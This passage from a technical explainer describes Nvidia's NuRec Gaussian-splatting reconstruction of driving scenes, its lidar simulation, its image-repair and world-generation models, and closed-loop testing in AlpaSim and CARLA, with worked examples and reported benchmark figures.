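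Each Gaussian has 59 adjustable numbers. NuRec starts the static part of the scene with about 2 million Gaussians by default, so the optimiser adjusts roughly 118 million numbers for a clip that may last only 20 seconds.

### From Gaussians to a pixel

To render an image, the original method flattens each ellipsoid into an ellipse on the image. The ellipse has the covariance

$$\Sigma' = J\,W\,\Sigma\,W^{T}J^{T}$$

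where *W* rotates the scene into the camera's axes and *J* describes how the image position changes when a point moves slightly away from the Gaussian's centre. The renderer sorts the Gaussians by distance and blends them from front to back. The contribution of Gaussian *i* at a pixel depends on *α*, its opacity multiplied by its density there, and on how much light the Gaussians in front of it let through:

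$$C=\sum_{i} c_i\,\alpha_i\,T_i,\qquad T_i=\prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

Suppose a ray passes the edge of the double-parked van's mirror and meets three Gaussians, with *α* values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The first has nothing in front of it, so its weight is 0.5, and half the light remains. The second takes half of the remaining light, so its weight is 0.25. The third takes 0.8 of the remaining quarter, so its weight is 0.2. The last 0.05 goes to the background, usually the sky.

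If the three have brightness values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and the sky has 1, the pixel's brightness is 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.37. In the reverse order, the weights would be 0.8, 0.1 and 0.05, with the sky's share still 0.05. The pixel's brightness would then be 0.58, so the renderer has to get the depth order right.

### Fitting the Gaussians to the recording

The weights also determine how the optimiser corrects the scene. Suppose the camera recorded 0.30 at this pixel, so the rendered value of 0.37 is too bright. Darkening the first Gaussian by 0.1 lowers the pixel by 0.05, while the same change to the third lowers it by 0.02. The optimiser calculates these effects for every number in the scene and changes each number in the direction that reduces the error. A surface that other objects nearly always hide has little effect on any image, so the recording contains little information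 for correcting it.

The error, or loss, has two parts for camera images. Turki, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SimULi*, an Nvidia method for simulating cameras and lidar together, use

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{camera}}=\lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{1}+\lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSIM}}$$

The first part is the average absolute difference between rendered and recorded pixels. The second compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small patches, which helps keep edges sharp. The two *λ* values set how much each part counts.

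Car cameras also adjust their exposure during a drive, for instance when the car leaves a tunnel. Without a correction for this, the optimiser would alter the colours of the street to match the change in exposure. Turki and colleagues therefore fit a separate colour correction that can vary between cameras and frames. They also fit a background image for the sky, which is too far away for its depth to be usefully estimated from the recording.

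NuRec's default run makes 30 passes through the training data, adjusting the Gaussians' positions and appearance as it goes, according to Nvidia's *Reconstruct an AV Scene with NuRec*. Since July 2025, its default strategy has moved nearly transparent Gaussians to places where they are more useful.

The usual measure of reconstruction quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For brightness values between 0 and 1, it is 10 log₁₀(1/MSE), where MSE is the average squared error per pixel. *Instant NuRec* (2026), an Nvidia report on a faster method, gives a PSNR of 34.38 decibels for ordinary NuRec on Nvidia's own test clips, which corresponds to a typical error of about 1.9% of the brightness range.

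PSNR averages error over the whole image, so it can hide an error that matters to a driver. If a distant pedestrian covered 0.05% of the pixels and all of those pixels were wrong by 0.3, the PSNR would fall by only about half a decibel. Nvidia added a PSNR for individual objects in October 2026, which should make such failures easier to find. A good score on the recorded views still does not rule out errors away from the recorded path, where there is less data to reconstruct the scene from.

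### Why car cameras need a different projection

The original projection assumes a pinhole camera, in which light travels in straight lines through a single point. It also treats the projection as linear near each Gaussian's centre, which is accurate for small, distant Gaussians but less so for large ones close to the camera. For example, if a Gaussian is centred 2 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right, a pinhole camera puts its centre at 2/2 = 1 on the image. It puts the points 1 metre nearer and 1 metre farther ahead at 2/1 = 2 and 2/3 = 0.67, while the linear approximation puts them at 1.5 and 0.5.

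Wide-angle lenses make this worse by strongly distorting the image near its edges. Most car cameras also have a rolling shutter, which reads the image row by row. If the readout takes 30 milliseconds and the car is travelling at 15 metres a second, the camera moves 45 centimetres between the first row and the last, so a single camera position is wrong for most of the image.

Turki and colleagues point out that straightening the images first and ignoring the shutter makes the reconstruction worse. The simulator would also be able to show only pinhole images to a driving model trained on distorted ones.

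Wu, Martinez Esturo and colleagues (2024), in *3DGUT*, solved this with the unscented transform, a method for estimating what a curved function does to a Gaussian. The program picks seven sample points, called sigma points. One is the centre, and the others lie in pairs on either side of it along the ellipsoid's three axes:

$$x_0=\mu,\qquad x_i^{\pm}=\mu\pm\sqrt{3+\lambda}\,(RS)_i,\quad i=1,2,3$$

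Here (*RS*)ᵢ is column *i* of the product of the rotation and scaling matrices, and *λ* sets how far out the points lie (it is unrelated to the loss weights). The program projects all seven points through the exact camera model, including lens distortion. A weighted average of the projected points gives the centre of the ellipse on the image, and their spread gives its covariance. The method doesn't need *J*, so a different lens only requires a different projection function.

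Because the program projects each point separately, it can also account for the rolling shutter by using the camera's position at the moment the camera reads the row where that point lands.

3DGUT uses the ellipse only to find which pixels a Gaussian might affect. To calculate *α*, the renderer works in three dimensions and finds the point along the pixel's ray where the Gaussian is densest. A small error in the ellipse therefore affects the image less than in the original method. Working with rays also lets the renderer follow reflections and refractions, which the original method cannot do.

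Schneider told Rubloff that 3DGUT kept the accuracy of ray tracing while being fast enough for practical use. In tests on two driving datasets, SimULi, which extends 3DGUT to lidar, rendered 10 to 20 times faster than ray-tracing methods and 1.5 to 10 times faster than earlier methods that project Gaussians onto the image. It also matched or beat those methods on many of the measures of camera and lidar quality. Nvidia's researchers ran these tests themselves, but the datasets are public, so others can try to repeat them.

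### Separating what moves

NuRec divides the scene into layers, with the road and buildings in one and moving objects in others. A moving car is in a different place in every frame, so if the optimiser treated it as part of the street, the car would appear smeared along its path or as faint copies.

In the version that Turki and colleagues describe, each moving object has its own set of Gaussians, which it keeps in coordinates relative to its box. The renderer puts them into the street at time *t* by applying the box's rotation *Rₜ* and position *pₜ*:

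$$\mu_{\text{world}}=R_t\,\mu_{\text{object}}+p_t,\qquad \Sigma_{\text{world}}=R_t\,\Sigma_{\text{object}}\,R_t^{T}$$

All frames that show the car then help to fit the same Gaussians. A developer can later give the box a different path, and the car moves with the box.

The quality of a reconstructed car depends heavily on its tracks. If a box lags 20 centimetres behind the real car in some frames, the number plate appears in different places on the reconstructed car and comes out blurred. SimULi lets the optimiser adjust the boxes slightly to reduce the image error. NuRec also has a version of this adjustment that restricts a vehicle to movements its wheels allow, since a car can't slide sideways.

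Nvidia has fixed several faults of this kind during 2026:

- In version 26.03, released in April, it corrected the classification of some vehicles behind the ego vehicle. NuRec had treated them as static when no camera saw them.
- In version 26.09, it removed a fault that could show two copies of an object where the software had split its track.
- In version 26.10, it corrected labels that NuRec had matched to the wrong camera frames.

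The double-parked van is an awkward case because it could move but doesn't. Since January 2026, NuRec has had a separate layer for stationary objects with boxes. The van should be easier to remove or replace when it is kept separate from the street. But if its door opens during the clip, a single rigid set of Gaussians can't reproduce the movement.

Pedestrians' arms and legs move relative to their bodies, so NuRec represents pedestrians with Gaussians that can shift over time. Its standard settings also split a pedestrian's track after five seconds of visibility, presumably because one set of Gaussians is hard to fit to a long walk. A brake light can change colour without moving, so NuRec also lets the appearance of vehicle and traffic lights vary over time. The 2025 release notes still listed night scenes with active lights as a weakness. The 2026 notes no longer list it, but they don't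 announce a solution.

### How NuRec uses and simulates lidar

Lidar points give the Gaussians good starting positions, and the measured distances stop the optimiser from settling on a shape that matches the images but is wrong. A blank wall, for example, looks much the same in the images whether the Gaussians put it at 20 metres or 21. NuRec can also work from cameras alone, in which case it starts the road from a surface estimated from the images.

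A driving system with its own lidar needs simulated lidar readings as well. In SimULi, the renderer treats a lidar scan as an image whose coordinates are angles. For a point at (*x*, *y*, *z*) relative to the sensor, these are

$$\phi=\operatorname{arctan2}(y,x),\qquad \omega=\arcsin(z/r),\qquad r=\sqrt{x^2+y^2+z^2}$$

where *φ* is the direction around the car, *ω* the angle up or down and *r* the distance. The renderer projects the seven sigma points into these coordinates and blends the Gaussians much as it does for a camera. It allows for the car's movement while the lidar spins, using the same method as for a rolling shutter.

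Each simulated lidar ray produces a distance, the strength of the returned light and the probability that no light returns (ray drop). Real lidars often get no return from dark or shiny surfaces, so a simulator that always returned a clean point would make those surfaces easier to detect than they really are. The lidar loss compares all three outputs with the recording.

Camera and lidar data never align perfectly because no calibration is exact. If one set of Gaussians has to fit both, giving more weight to the lidar improves the distances but makes the images worse, and giving more weight to the camera does the opposite. Turki and colleagues therefore use a separate set for each sensor and add a small penalty that keeps the camera's Gaussians near the surfaces the lidar detected. They report that this reduced average image and depth errors by up to 40% compared with existing methods. It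 also made lidar rendering two to three times faster, because the renderer can ignore the camera's Gaussians.

Lidar beams also widen with distance. A beam may hit only the edge of a traffic sign and still return a strong signal, so a reconstruction that treats beams as infinitely thin lines makes the sign too large. SimULi corrects for this with a filter.

*Instant NuRec* measures the accuracy of NuRec's simulated lidar with the Chamfer distance, which is the average distance from each simulated point to the nearest real one plus the average distance from each real point to the nearest simulated one. NuRec's score is 0.204. Most of this, 0.124, comes from real points that the simulation covers poorly, and the other 0.080 comes from simulated points in the wrong place. If the unit is metres, as seems likely, simulated points are on average about 8 centimetres from the nearest real one.

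### What the USDZ file contains

NuRec packages the finished scene as a USDZ file, a zip archive based on Universal Scene Description, a common format for 3D scenes. Nvidia's *How NuRec Works* lists its contents:

- the fitted Gaussians and the data that go with them
- a map of the drivable roads in the OpenDRIVE format
- files that describe the scene, including its background lighting
- the tracks of other road users and the path of the recording car

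During a simulation, a rendering service uses the file to produce images from wherever the ego vehicle is.

Gaussians produce good images but no solid surface for a car to drive on, so NuRec can also export the ground as a mesh of triangles. Until October 2026, a fault in the camera-based version of this tool could delete the road the ego vehicle had driven over. A thin band of points across the road split the mesh in two, and the clean-up step discarded the smaller piece. The street could still look intact because the images come from the Gaussians, so developers have to check the mesh separately.

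### How long a clip takes

*Instant NuRec* reports that ordinary NuRec takes roughly 75 minutes to reconstruct a scene from a clip of up to 30 seconds, but it doesn't name the GPU. Nvidia engineers who worked on the software's speed in 2026 say reconstruction took between just over an hour and several hours when they began. They found that the GPU spent much of each step waiting for small preparatory jobs instead of rendering. Combining the work of one preparatory function made that function almost 50 times faster. In the long term, they aim to reconstruct a 30-second recording in about 30 seconds.

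The hardware is less of an obstacle. The *Neural Reconstruction Container* requires a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, and Nvidia recommends at least 48, which a single professional graphics card can provide. NuRec can use several GPUs, although Nvidia said in August 2025 that quality stopped improving beyond six.

Reconstructing 10,000 clips at 75 minutes each would take 12,500 hours on one machine. Instant NuRec avoids most of this work by using a network that has already learned to reconstruct streets. Nvidia trained it for about six days on about 40,000 driving clips. The network takes images from one to five calibrated cameras and predicts the Gaussians in a single pass. This takes about 1.5 seconds, so the same 10,000 clips would take a little over four hours.

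The faster scenes are less accurate. On Nvidia's test clips, PSNR drops from 34.38 to 29.93 decibels, which means the typical error rises from 1.9% to 3.2% of the brightness range. A program that detects objects in the rendered images does almost as well, with precision falling from 0.970 to 0.955 and recall from 0.955 to 0.940. The lidar version takes about 20 seconds, and its error, measured by Chamfer distance, rises from 0.204 to 0.286. The network also describes each moving point with only three positions joined by straight lines, which is too coarse for a pedestrian's arms and legs. It needs further training for cars with cameras in unusual places.

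Nvidia recommends combining the two methods. Instant NuRec produces the first version of the scene, and ordinary NuRec then refines it against the recording. Nvidia expects this to cut the number of optimisation steps significantly without reducing quality, but it gives no total time for the combined process. On a sample clip of about 2 gigabytes, Instant NuRec produces 1.88 million Gaussians.

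## New viewpoints, repairs and invented variations

NuRec's scenes look best from the recorded path, but a driving model under test won't stay exactly on it. The model may pass the double-parked van a metre further out than the human did, or wait behind it and drift towards the kerb. The renderer then has to produce a novel view, which is an image from a new position.

### Why images get worse away from the recorded path

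Some surfaces are missing because, as Cao, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Asset Harvester*, methods like NuRec's can reconstruct only what the sensors observed. The human driver overtook the van on the left, so the cameras recorded its rear, its left side and, looking back, its front. No camera saw the kerb side or the strip of road next to it. An image rendered from a position where these should be visible has a hole there or shows whatever lies behind them.

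Other surfaces are present but have the wrong shape. A single image can't distinguish a sign 20 metres ahead from one that is 10% larger and 22 metres ahead. Images from other angles would distinguish them, but on a straight road a car's cameras record most things from a narrow range of directions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Difix3D+*, call the general problem "shape-radiance ambiguity", meaning that a reconstructed scene can reproduce every recorded image perfectly and still have the wrong geometry. If the optimiser put the 20-metre sign at 22 metres, moving the camera 3.5 metres sideways would make the sign appear about 30 centimetres from where it should be. Lidar prevents many of these errors, but thin railings and distant buildings return few lidar points.

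Light causes a third kind of error. The Gaussians store the colours that the cameras recorded, so the van's shadow is a dark patch of road that stays if a developer removes the van. Reflections can also be wrong, because a Gaussian's colour is reliable only from the viewing directions in the recording. From other directions, a wet road may shine in the wrong place.

### How much quality falls over one lane

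Researchers measure these errors in several ways:

- PSNR, from the previous section, compares two images pixel by pixel. Higher is better.
- LPIPS compares two images using the internal features of a trained vision network, which is closer to how people judge similarity. Lower is better.
- FID compares the statistics of such features across a whole set of rendered images and a set of real ones. Lower is better.
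- FVD does the same for video, so it also penalises flicker and unnatural movement.

PSNR and LPIPS require a real image taken from the same position as the rendered one, and there usually isn't one for a viewpoint one lane away. Most studies therefore use FID. *WorldSplat* (2025), for example, shifts the camera sideways and uses FID to compare the rendered images with the original frames.

The table gives FID scores for several reconstruction methods at different sideways shifts. The scores come from *AutoSplat* (2024), *DriveSplat* (2025) and *Drive2Gauss* (2026), which used different tests, so only scores from the same study are comparable.

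| Method | Study | 1 m | 2 m | 3 m | 4 m | 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmerNeRF | AutoSplat | – | 90.4 | 102.8 | – | – |
| AutoSplat | AutoSplat | – | 68.7 | 83.0 | – | – |
| OmniRe | DriveSplat | 41.8 | 60.4 | – | – | 155.9 |
| DriveSplat | DriveSplat | 35.8 | 50.0 | – | – | 149.3 |
| Drive2Gauss | Drive2Gauss | 38.4 | 59.6 | – | 101.2 | – |

A lane is about 3.5 metres wide. Linear interpolation between DriveSplat's last two scores gives an FID of roughly 100 at that distance, twice the value at 2 metres. The choice of method matters less further out, with all five methods in that study scoring between 149 and 156 at 5 metres.

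Some of the increase could come from the change of position itself, since even a perfect image from the next lane differs from the original frame. This part is probably small, because in a separate test in *Drive2Gauss*, images that a repair model had cleaned scored only 9.0 at 4 metres.

Some of the visible faults matter for driving. *WorldSplat* reports that OmniRe often loses lane markings and railings. *EVolSplat4D* (2026) finds blur and distortion in OmniRe and another method after a 3-metre shift. Its own method, which predicts the scene in a single pass, keeps nearby lane markings clear but gets worse in the distant background.

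None of these figures is for NuRec, but *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), Nvidia's paper on a generated alternative to it, reports the same pattern: NuRec's FVD rises rapidly as the simulated car moves away from the recorded path.

### Repairing the images

Nvidia's first repair model, Difix, is a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. Wu and colleagues found that a bad rendering resembles an image with a moderate amount of noise, so the network needs little extra training to remove rendering faults. Difix corrects a faulty image in a single step, using the nearest recorded image as a reference for real colours and textures.

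Training requires pairs of images of the same view, one faulty and one clean. For driving scenes, Wu and colleagues reconstructed a drive, rendered it from a path 1 to 6 metres to the side, and built a second reconstruction from those renderings. They then rendered the original path from the second reconstruction, which produced images with typical novel-view faults to pair with the real ones. They made other pairs by stopping a reconstruction early or by fitting it to one camera and rendering the view from another.

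Developers can use the model in two ways. In online mode, it cleans each image after rendering. In offline mode, the corrected images go back into the reconstruction. The program moves the camera slightly towards the new path, renders and cleans the view, adds it to the training images, and continues fitting for 1,500 steps before moving the camera again. Small moves help because the model invents more when it has less to work from.

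The two modes improve different things, as a test on 12 everyday scenes illustrates:

| Method | PSNR | FID |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 17.29 | 134.65 |
| Cleaning after rendering | 17.40 | 49.87 |
| Feeding corrected views back | 18.08 | 63.77 |
| Both | 18.32 | 49.44 |

Cleaning alone made the images look much more real but barely closer to the actual scene. It also caused flicker, because the model could fill the same gap differently in successive frames. Feeding the views back improved accuracy but made the images somewhat less sharp. *ArtiFixer* (2026), a newer Nvidia method, has the same trade-off.

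Wu and colleagues reconstructed 20 driving scenes from a car's centre camera and tested them against views from its two side cameras. Using both modes improved PSNR from 19.95 to 21.75 decibels, LPIPS from 0.530 to 0.402 and FID from 91.4 to 73.1. The typical pixel error fell from 10.1% to 8.2% of the brightness range, which is still over four times the 1.9% that NuRec achieves on recorded views, although the scenes and the reconstruction method were different.

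Nvidia then developed Difix into Fixer, and in November 2025 moved Fixer to a Cosmos base model. Nvidia's *Fixer* (2025) gives a run time of 26.5 milliseconds per image on an H100, a data-centre GPU. In Nvidia's *How to Enhance 3D Gaussian Reconstruction Quality for Simulation*, the PSNR of a sample scene barely rises, from 16.58 to 16.61, though Nvidia describes the repaired scenes as looking "significantly more realistic". Both can be true, because a sharp, plausible road surface may be no closer to the real one than the blurry surface it replaced.

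Nvidia's *Use Harmonizer for Post-Processing* now recommends a third model, Harmonizer, instead of Difix and Fixer. Harmonizer uses up to four of its previous output frames to reduce flicker, and it adds shadows and matches colours when a developer puts a new object into the scene. In *DiffusionHarmonizer*, Zhang, Tóthová and colleagues (2026) tested it on 13 driving scenes with the path shifted by 2 metres. Its FID was 120, against 130 for the best of three general-purpose image and video editors. In a user study, 45 participants preferred its output to the closest competitor's 84% of the time. The main comparison doesn't include the unrepaired images or Fixer, so it doesn't show how much Harmonizer improves on either.

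Harmonizer takes 212 milliseconds to repair an image on an H100. A 20-second test with four cameras at 10 images a second produces 800 images, which one GPU would repair in just under three minutes. A million such tests would take the same GPU more than five years.

### What a repair can invent or remove

The rendered image might have a faint grey smear between the van and a parked car. The smear could be a badly reconstructed pedestrian or a few stray Gaussians. The repair model may sharpen it into a person or smooth it into road, and either image would look clean.

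Wu and colleagues tested how strongly the model should denoise. On a scale up to 1,000, a setting of 10 left most faults in place, while 600 removed them but also changed the content of the image. They chose 200 as a compromise. They warn that the model has to invent more as the camera moves further from the recorded views, which is where developers need repairs most.

Zhang and colleagues report that general-purpose editors often added content that didn't fit the scene. Harmonizer preserved the layout better, scoring 0.92 for similarity between the image before and after repair, against 0.83 for the next best model. But, like PSNR, this score can stay high despite an error that affects only a distant pedestrian. It can also be high if the pedestrian was already missing before the repair.

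If offline repair invents an object, that object becomes part of the 3D scene and looks consistent from every angle, so an engineer is less likely to notice it than one that flickers. Camera and lidar data may also conflict, because Fixer and Harmonizer correct only the camera images. A car that uses both sensors could receive an image of a pedestrian with no matching lidar points.

A useful check would be to run an object detector before and after repair and compare its detections with the labelled boxes. The main results in the *Difix3D+* and *DiffusionHarmonizer* papers concern image quality and don't include this comparison. Nvidia warns that Fixer may not remove every fault and asks developers to verify the scenes.

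### Taking objects from one recording and putting them in another

The reconstructed van has only the sides that the cameras saw, so turning it around exposes missing surfaces. Nvidia's Asset Harvester tool makes complete objects. It uses the labelled boxes to crop an object out of the recording and keeps a few clear images from different angles. A diffusion model then generates 16 views from all around it, and a second network converts them into Gaussians. This takes about six seconds on an H100. A developer could take a cyclist from another drive and send them through the gap to the left of the van, and Harmonizer would add the shadow.

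The model's guess at the unseen side will be good for most vans, because their two sides are similar, but it can't show whether the kerbside door was open.

Cao and colleagues compared the generated objects with held-out real views. Asset Harvester had a PSNR of 22.2 decibels, against 20.7 for the best competing method. Its PSNR was lowest for riders, a class that includes cyclists and motorcyclists, at 19.8. Only 41 of the 2,206 objects in this test were riders, which is little evidence for a class that is among the most important for a robotaxi to avoid.

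Pedestrians require another step, in which an image editor changes the person's pose to a neutral one with the arms held slightly out. The tool then builds a figure that software can animate. A separate network generates the movement, so the way the person walks doesn't come from the recording, though their appearance partly does.

Developers can also move the cameras. An Nvidia tutorial, *Generating Autonomous Vehicles Neural Reconstruction With Open-Source Physical AI Agent Skills*, re-renders a recorded drive with the front camera half a metre higher. This could let a carmaker reuse recordings from a saloon when developing a taller vehicle.

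### How Cosmos changes the weather

Changing the light is harder than moving a van because each Gaussian's colour includes the recorded light. Cosmos, Nvidia's family of video-generating networks called world models, avoids the problem by producing new video. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (Ali, Fidler and colleagues, 2025) presented Cosmos-Transfer2.5, one of the versions that can restyle an existing scene. In Nvidia's *Accelerating AV Simulation with Neural Reconstruction and World Foundation Models*, an earlier version turned one reconstructed drive into variants with snow, evening light, sunset glare and ivy on the buildings.

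The newest driving versions build on *Cosmos 3* (2026). According to Nvidia's *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026), they take a caption and a set of simple drawings, one for each camera. The drawings show lane lines, traffic signals and a box for every road user, while the caption describes the weather, light, road surface and appearance of objects. The network starts from random noise and gradually removes it, guided by the drawings and caption. It can produce up to 11 camera views and a matching lidar scan.

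The drawing fixes the road layout, the signals and the position and movement of road users. The caption sets the weather. Everything else can change, including shop fronts, clothes and potholes. In a snowy version of the van scene, the traffic still moves as it did on the original dry day unless a developer changes its paths. The snow doesn't make the road slippery, because grip depends on the simulator's model of the car.

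Even the fixed parts don't always come out as instructed. Nvidia used an automatic grader to check 319 videos against their drawings. The table gives the grader's F1 scores, except in the last column, which comes from human reviewers. An F1 score of 1 is a perfect match, and the score falls when a video leaves out objects that are in the drawing or adds others.

| Model | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Correct weather |
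|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Transfer2.5 | 0.741 | 0.137 | 0.151 | 89.7% |
| Cosmos 3, whole clips | 0.908 | 0.386 | 0.537 | 90.9% |
| Cosmos 3, live | 0.853 | 0.389 | 0.428 | 81.0% |

The results are good for vehicles and much improved for people, but the score of 0.39 for people is still poor. The grader may miss some pedestrians in the video, but human reviewers weren't much more positive, giving pedestrians about 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 3.

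These errors affect both training and testing with the videos. A training label may mark a pedestrian where the image has none, and during a test the simulator may record a collision with someone who did not appear in the video.

### Do thousands of cases become millions?

In *Physical AI Takes the Wheel*, Nvidia states that NuRec and Cosmos turn "thousands of real-world corner cases into millions of combinations" of driving behaviour, traffic, weather, lighting and sensor conditions. These numbers are arithmetically plausible. For example, five kinds of weather, five of lighting and eight traffic patterns make 200 versions of each case, so 5,000 cases become a million.

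But these are not a million independent situations. All 200 versions of the van scene have the same street, the same van and the same basic problem. If the driving model fails in one because it doesn't recognise a double-parked van, it will probably fail in most of the others. Statisticians have a standard formula for how many independent observations such a sample is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

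Here *n* is the total number of tests, *m* the number of versions of each case and *ρ* the correlation between results for versions of the same case. If *ρ* is 0.5, the million tests provide as much evidence as about 10,000 independent ones. If it is 0.1, they provide as much as about 48,000. The actual *ρ* depends on the driving model and on how much the versions differ, but it would have to be very close to zero for "millions" to describe the evidence fairly.

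The variations are still useful, and they work well for testing situations similar to known problems. A model that passes the van safely at noon may fail when a low sun shines into its cameras, and developers can use the variations to find that failure before passengers ride in the car. But they can't show how the model would handle a burst water main if no recording has one and nobody thought to add it.

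Generated worlds can add a few new kinds of situation, but somebody still has to think of each one. For example, one version of OmniDreams lets a developer paint an unusual object, such as an uncommon animal, into the first frame, and the network then generates its movement.

### Reconstructed and generated worlds

OmniDreams can replace NuRec's camera images altogether. It has 2 billion parameters, and Nvidia trained it on about 21,500 hours of driving. It starts from one real image, a caption and a drawing of the road, then generates the next images as the driving model steers.

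To compare realism, Nvidia replayed paths from closed-loop tests in both NuRec and OmniDreams. Their FVD scores were similar near the recorded path. Further away, NuRec's scores got much worse, while OmniDreams' stayed fairly stable. OmniDreams also produces more natural pedestrians. Nvidia doesn't mention Harmonizer in its account of the test. Using it would probably have narrowed the gap.

FVD also favours a generated world because it measures whether the video resembles real driving, not whether it shows this particular street. If OmniDreams puts a hedge where there is really a driveway, its score may not drop. NuRec is better for replaying a particular near miss on roughly the same path, while OmniDreams is better for testing the car in a different lane or adding a storm.

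Reconstruction is also more consistent over time. NuRec represents a building with the same set of Gaussians throughout. OmniDreams directly uses only about the last second of its own video, plus the first frame, and small errors accumulate. Over 20 seconds, its FVD worsened from 95.5 in the first quarter to 268.4 in the last, even after extra training to reduce the drift. The live Cosmos 3 model from November 2026 does better. Nvidia ran two scenes for an hour each, repeating the same instructions, and found no lasting decline in the quality scores. Objects could still change appearance or behave implausibly during long runs.

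Nvidia argues that OmniDreams is a faithful substitute for the real world because it and NuRec ranked four driving models in the same order on 501 scenes. This result is weaker support than it sounds because the comparison was with another simulator, and three of the four models were Alpamayo 1.5 with different numbers of cameras. The test also counted incidents only while the car was within 4 metres of the recorded path, so it provides little evidence about larger departures, where a generated world would be most useful.

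The generated images take more computing power to produce. One GB300, a recent Nvidia data-centre GPU, can generate 68 images a second for a single camera but only 12 a second for each of four. Using 16 of these GPUs raises the four-camera rate to 105.

Wayve and Waymo are also building generated worlds. According to *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, Wayve's GAIA-2 lets users control the weather, other road users and the ego vehicle's movement, and generates views from cameras all round the car. Waymo's World Model, from 2026, adapts a model in the style of Genie, which learns interactive worlds from internet video. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* lists Waymo's model among those that generate camera and lidar data together. Nvidia's measurements compare its new models mainly with NuRec and older Cosmos versions, so they don't show whether Nvidia is ahead of Waymo, Wayve or Tesla.

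Developers can combine reconstruction with generation. Nvidia has also trained a version of OmniDreams to repair NuRec's images. The reconstruction supplies the real street, and the generator fills in what the cameras missed. This seems the most promising combination for tests that stay close to a recorded drive, although Nvidia's evidence for it consists of example images.

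## Driving through the reconstructed scene in closed loop

A NuRec scene supplies images and lidar readings, but separate software has to move the car and detect collisions. Nvidia's open-source AlpaSim does both. Nvidia released it with about 900 reconstructed scenes and now offers more than 1,500 to the public, each about 20 seconds long and made from six camera views.

### One step of the simulation

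AlpaSim splits the work among separate programs, or services, and a central one, the Runtime, coordinates them. At 10 steps a second, each step covers a tenth of a second of driving and goes roughly as follows:

1. The Runtime sends the Renderer the current position and angle of each camera, and the Renderer returns images from the NuRec scene.
2. The Driver, which contains the driving model under test, receives the images, the ego vehicle's recent motion and its route. It returns a planned path.
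3. The Controller works out the steering, acceleration and braking needed to follow that path, and a model of the vehicle calculates where the car ends up. The Physics service presumably keeps it on the road surface.
4. TrafficSim supplies new positions for the other road users.
5. The Runtime advances the clock, and the next step starts from the car's new position.

Suppose the model steers slightly further left around the double-parked van than the human did. After one step, the car may be only a centimetre or two off the recorded path. The next images show the street from the car's new position, and the model uses them to plan again. After 30 steps, the car may be half a metre off, or the model may have corrected the error.

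The services exchange messages through gRPC, a system that lets one program call a function in another, even on a different machine. According to Nvidia's *Use the NuRec gRPC API Server*, a request for a camera image includes the scene, the image size and the lens. It also includes the camera's position at the start and end of the exposure, which the renderer needs to reproduce a rolling shutter. The request can also list the positions of other road users, but NuRec ignores them unless the developer has switched on editing. Without editing, the images show road users where they were in the recording, even if the simulator has moved them.

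Nvidia warns that when editing is on, NuRec 26.10 draws only the road users on the list, unless the list is empty. If a developer moves one cyclist and sends only that cyclist's position, every other moving road user disappears from the image, and NuRec still returns the status "OK". The driving model could then pass the van and crash into an oncoming car that its cameras never showed. NuRec also returns "OK" with a badly smeared image if the camera's position contains an invalid number. Developers therefore have to check the images themselves.

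Because the services are separate, developers can replace one without rewriting the rest. They can plug in their own driving model, or use OmniDreams instead of NuRec to produce the images.

### From a planned path to a moving car

The driving model outputs a path, and a car can't follow every path exactly. The simplest vehicle models treat the car as a bicycle with one front and one rear wheel. During a short time Δ*t*, its heading changes by

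$$\Delta\theta=\frac{v}{L}\tan(\delta)\,\Delta t$$

where *v* is the speed, *L* the distance between the axles and *δ* the steering angle. A car with 3 metres between its axles, travelling at 10 metres a second with its front wheels turned by 5 degrees, moves forward 1 metre in a step and turns by 1.7 degrees. More detailed models add tyre slip, the car's weight and delays in the brakes.

Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker that uses parts of NuRec, considers such detail less important than a predictable controller. *Scaling Neural Reconstruction for Closed-Loop Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, a joint paper by Nvidia and Li Auto, describes the carmaker's use of model predictive control. This controller uses a model of the car to compare possible sequences of steering and braking commands over the next few seconds. It carries out the first part of the best sequence, then repeats the calculation. Li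 Auto requires the car to stay within 20 centimetres of the planned path sideways and 50 centimetres lengthways. This is adequate for most driving, but 20 centimetres is a lot if the plan leaves only half a metre between the car and the van.

A poor match between the driving model and the controller can cause worse failures. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model, for a public competition in AlpaSim and came third in one of its two tracks. When they passed the model's path directly to AlpaSim's controller, the car spun in 32 of 433 scenes. The controller tries to reach each planned position on time and has no penalty for steering, so if the plan requires harder braking than the car can manage, the controller turns the car instead.

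Gao and colleagues added a layer of code that keeps the shape of the path but recalculates the speed along it. This eliminated the spins and raised the average score from 0.785 to 0.908 out of 1. Most of the gain came from the layer's rule for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. When the layer kept the model's speeds, the car still spun in 4 scenes and the score was only 0.790.

The competition also lets teams adjust some of the controller's settings, according to Nvidia's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026). Its rankings therefore compare whole systems, so a small difference between two entries may have little to do with their neural networks.

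### NuRec inside CARLA

The simulator CARLA normally renders its streets with a game engine. It added NuRec support in September 2025 (MattRoweEAIF, 2025, *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*). CARLA supplies the map, moves the ego vehicle and all other road users, and requests images from NuRec. CARLA's map has to line up with NuRec's reconstruction of the street, because CARLA calculates where the car is on the road while NuRec produces what the car's cameras record.

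AlpaSim includes the driving model in the loop from the start. The example script in CARLA's guide only replays a recorded drive, showing the NuRec images beside those from CARLA's own cameras. To run a closed-loop test in CARLA, a developer has to connect a driving model and add the scoring. Nvidia's *How to Instantly Render Real-World Scenes in Interactive Simulation* described the CARLA integration as experimental.

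CARLA appeals more to developers who already use it or want to write their own scenarios. They can give vehicles new paths and use traffic models from other companies. Nvidia mentions Inverted AI, which makes a model of road users' behaviour, and Foretellix, whose software generates variations of a scenario.

### How much computing a run takes

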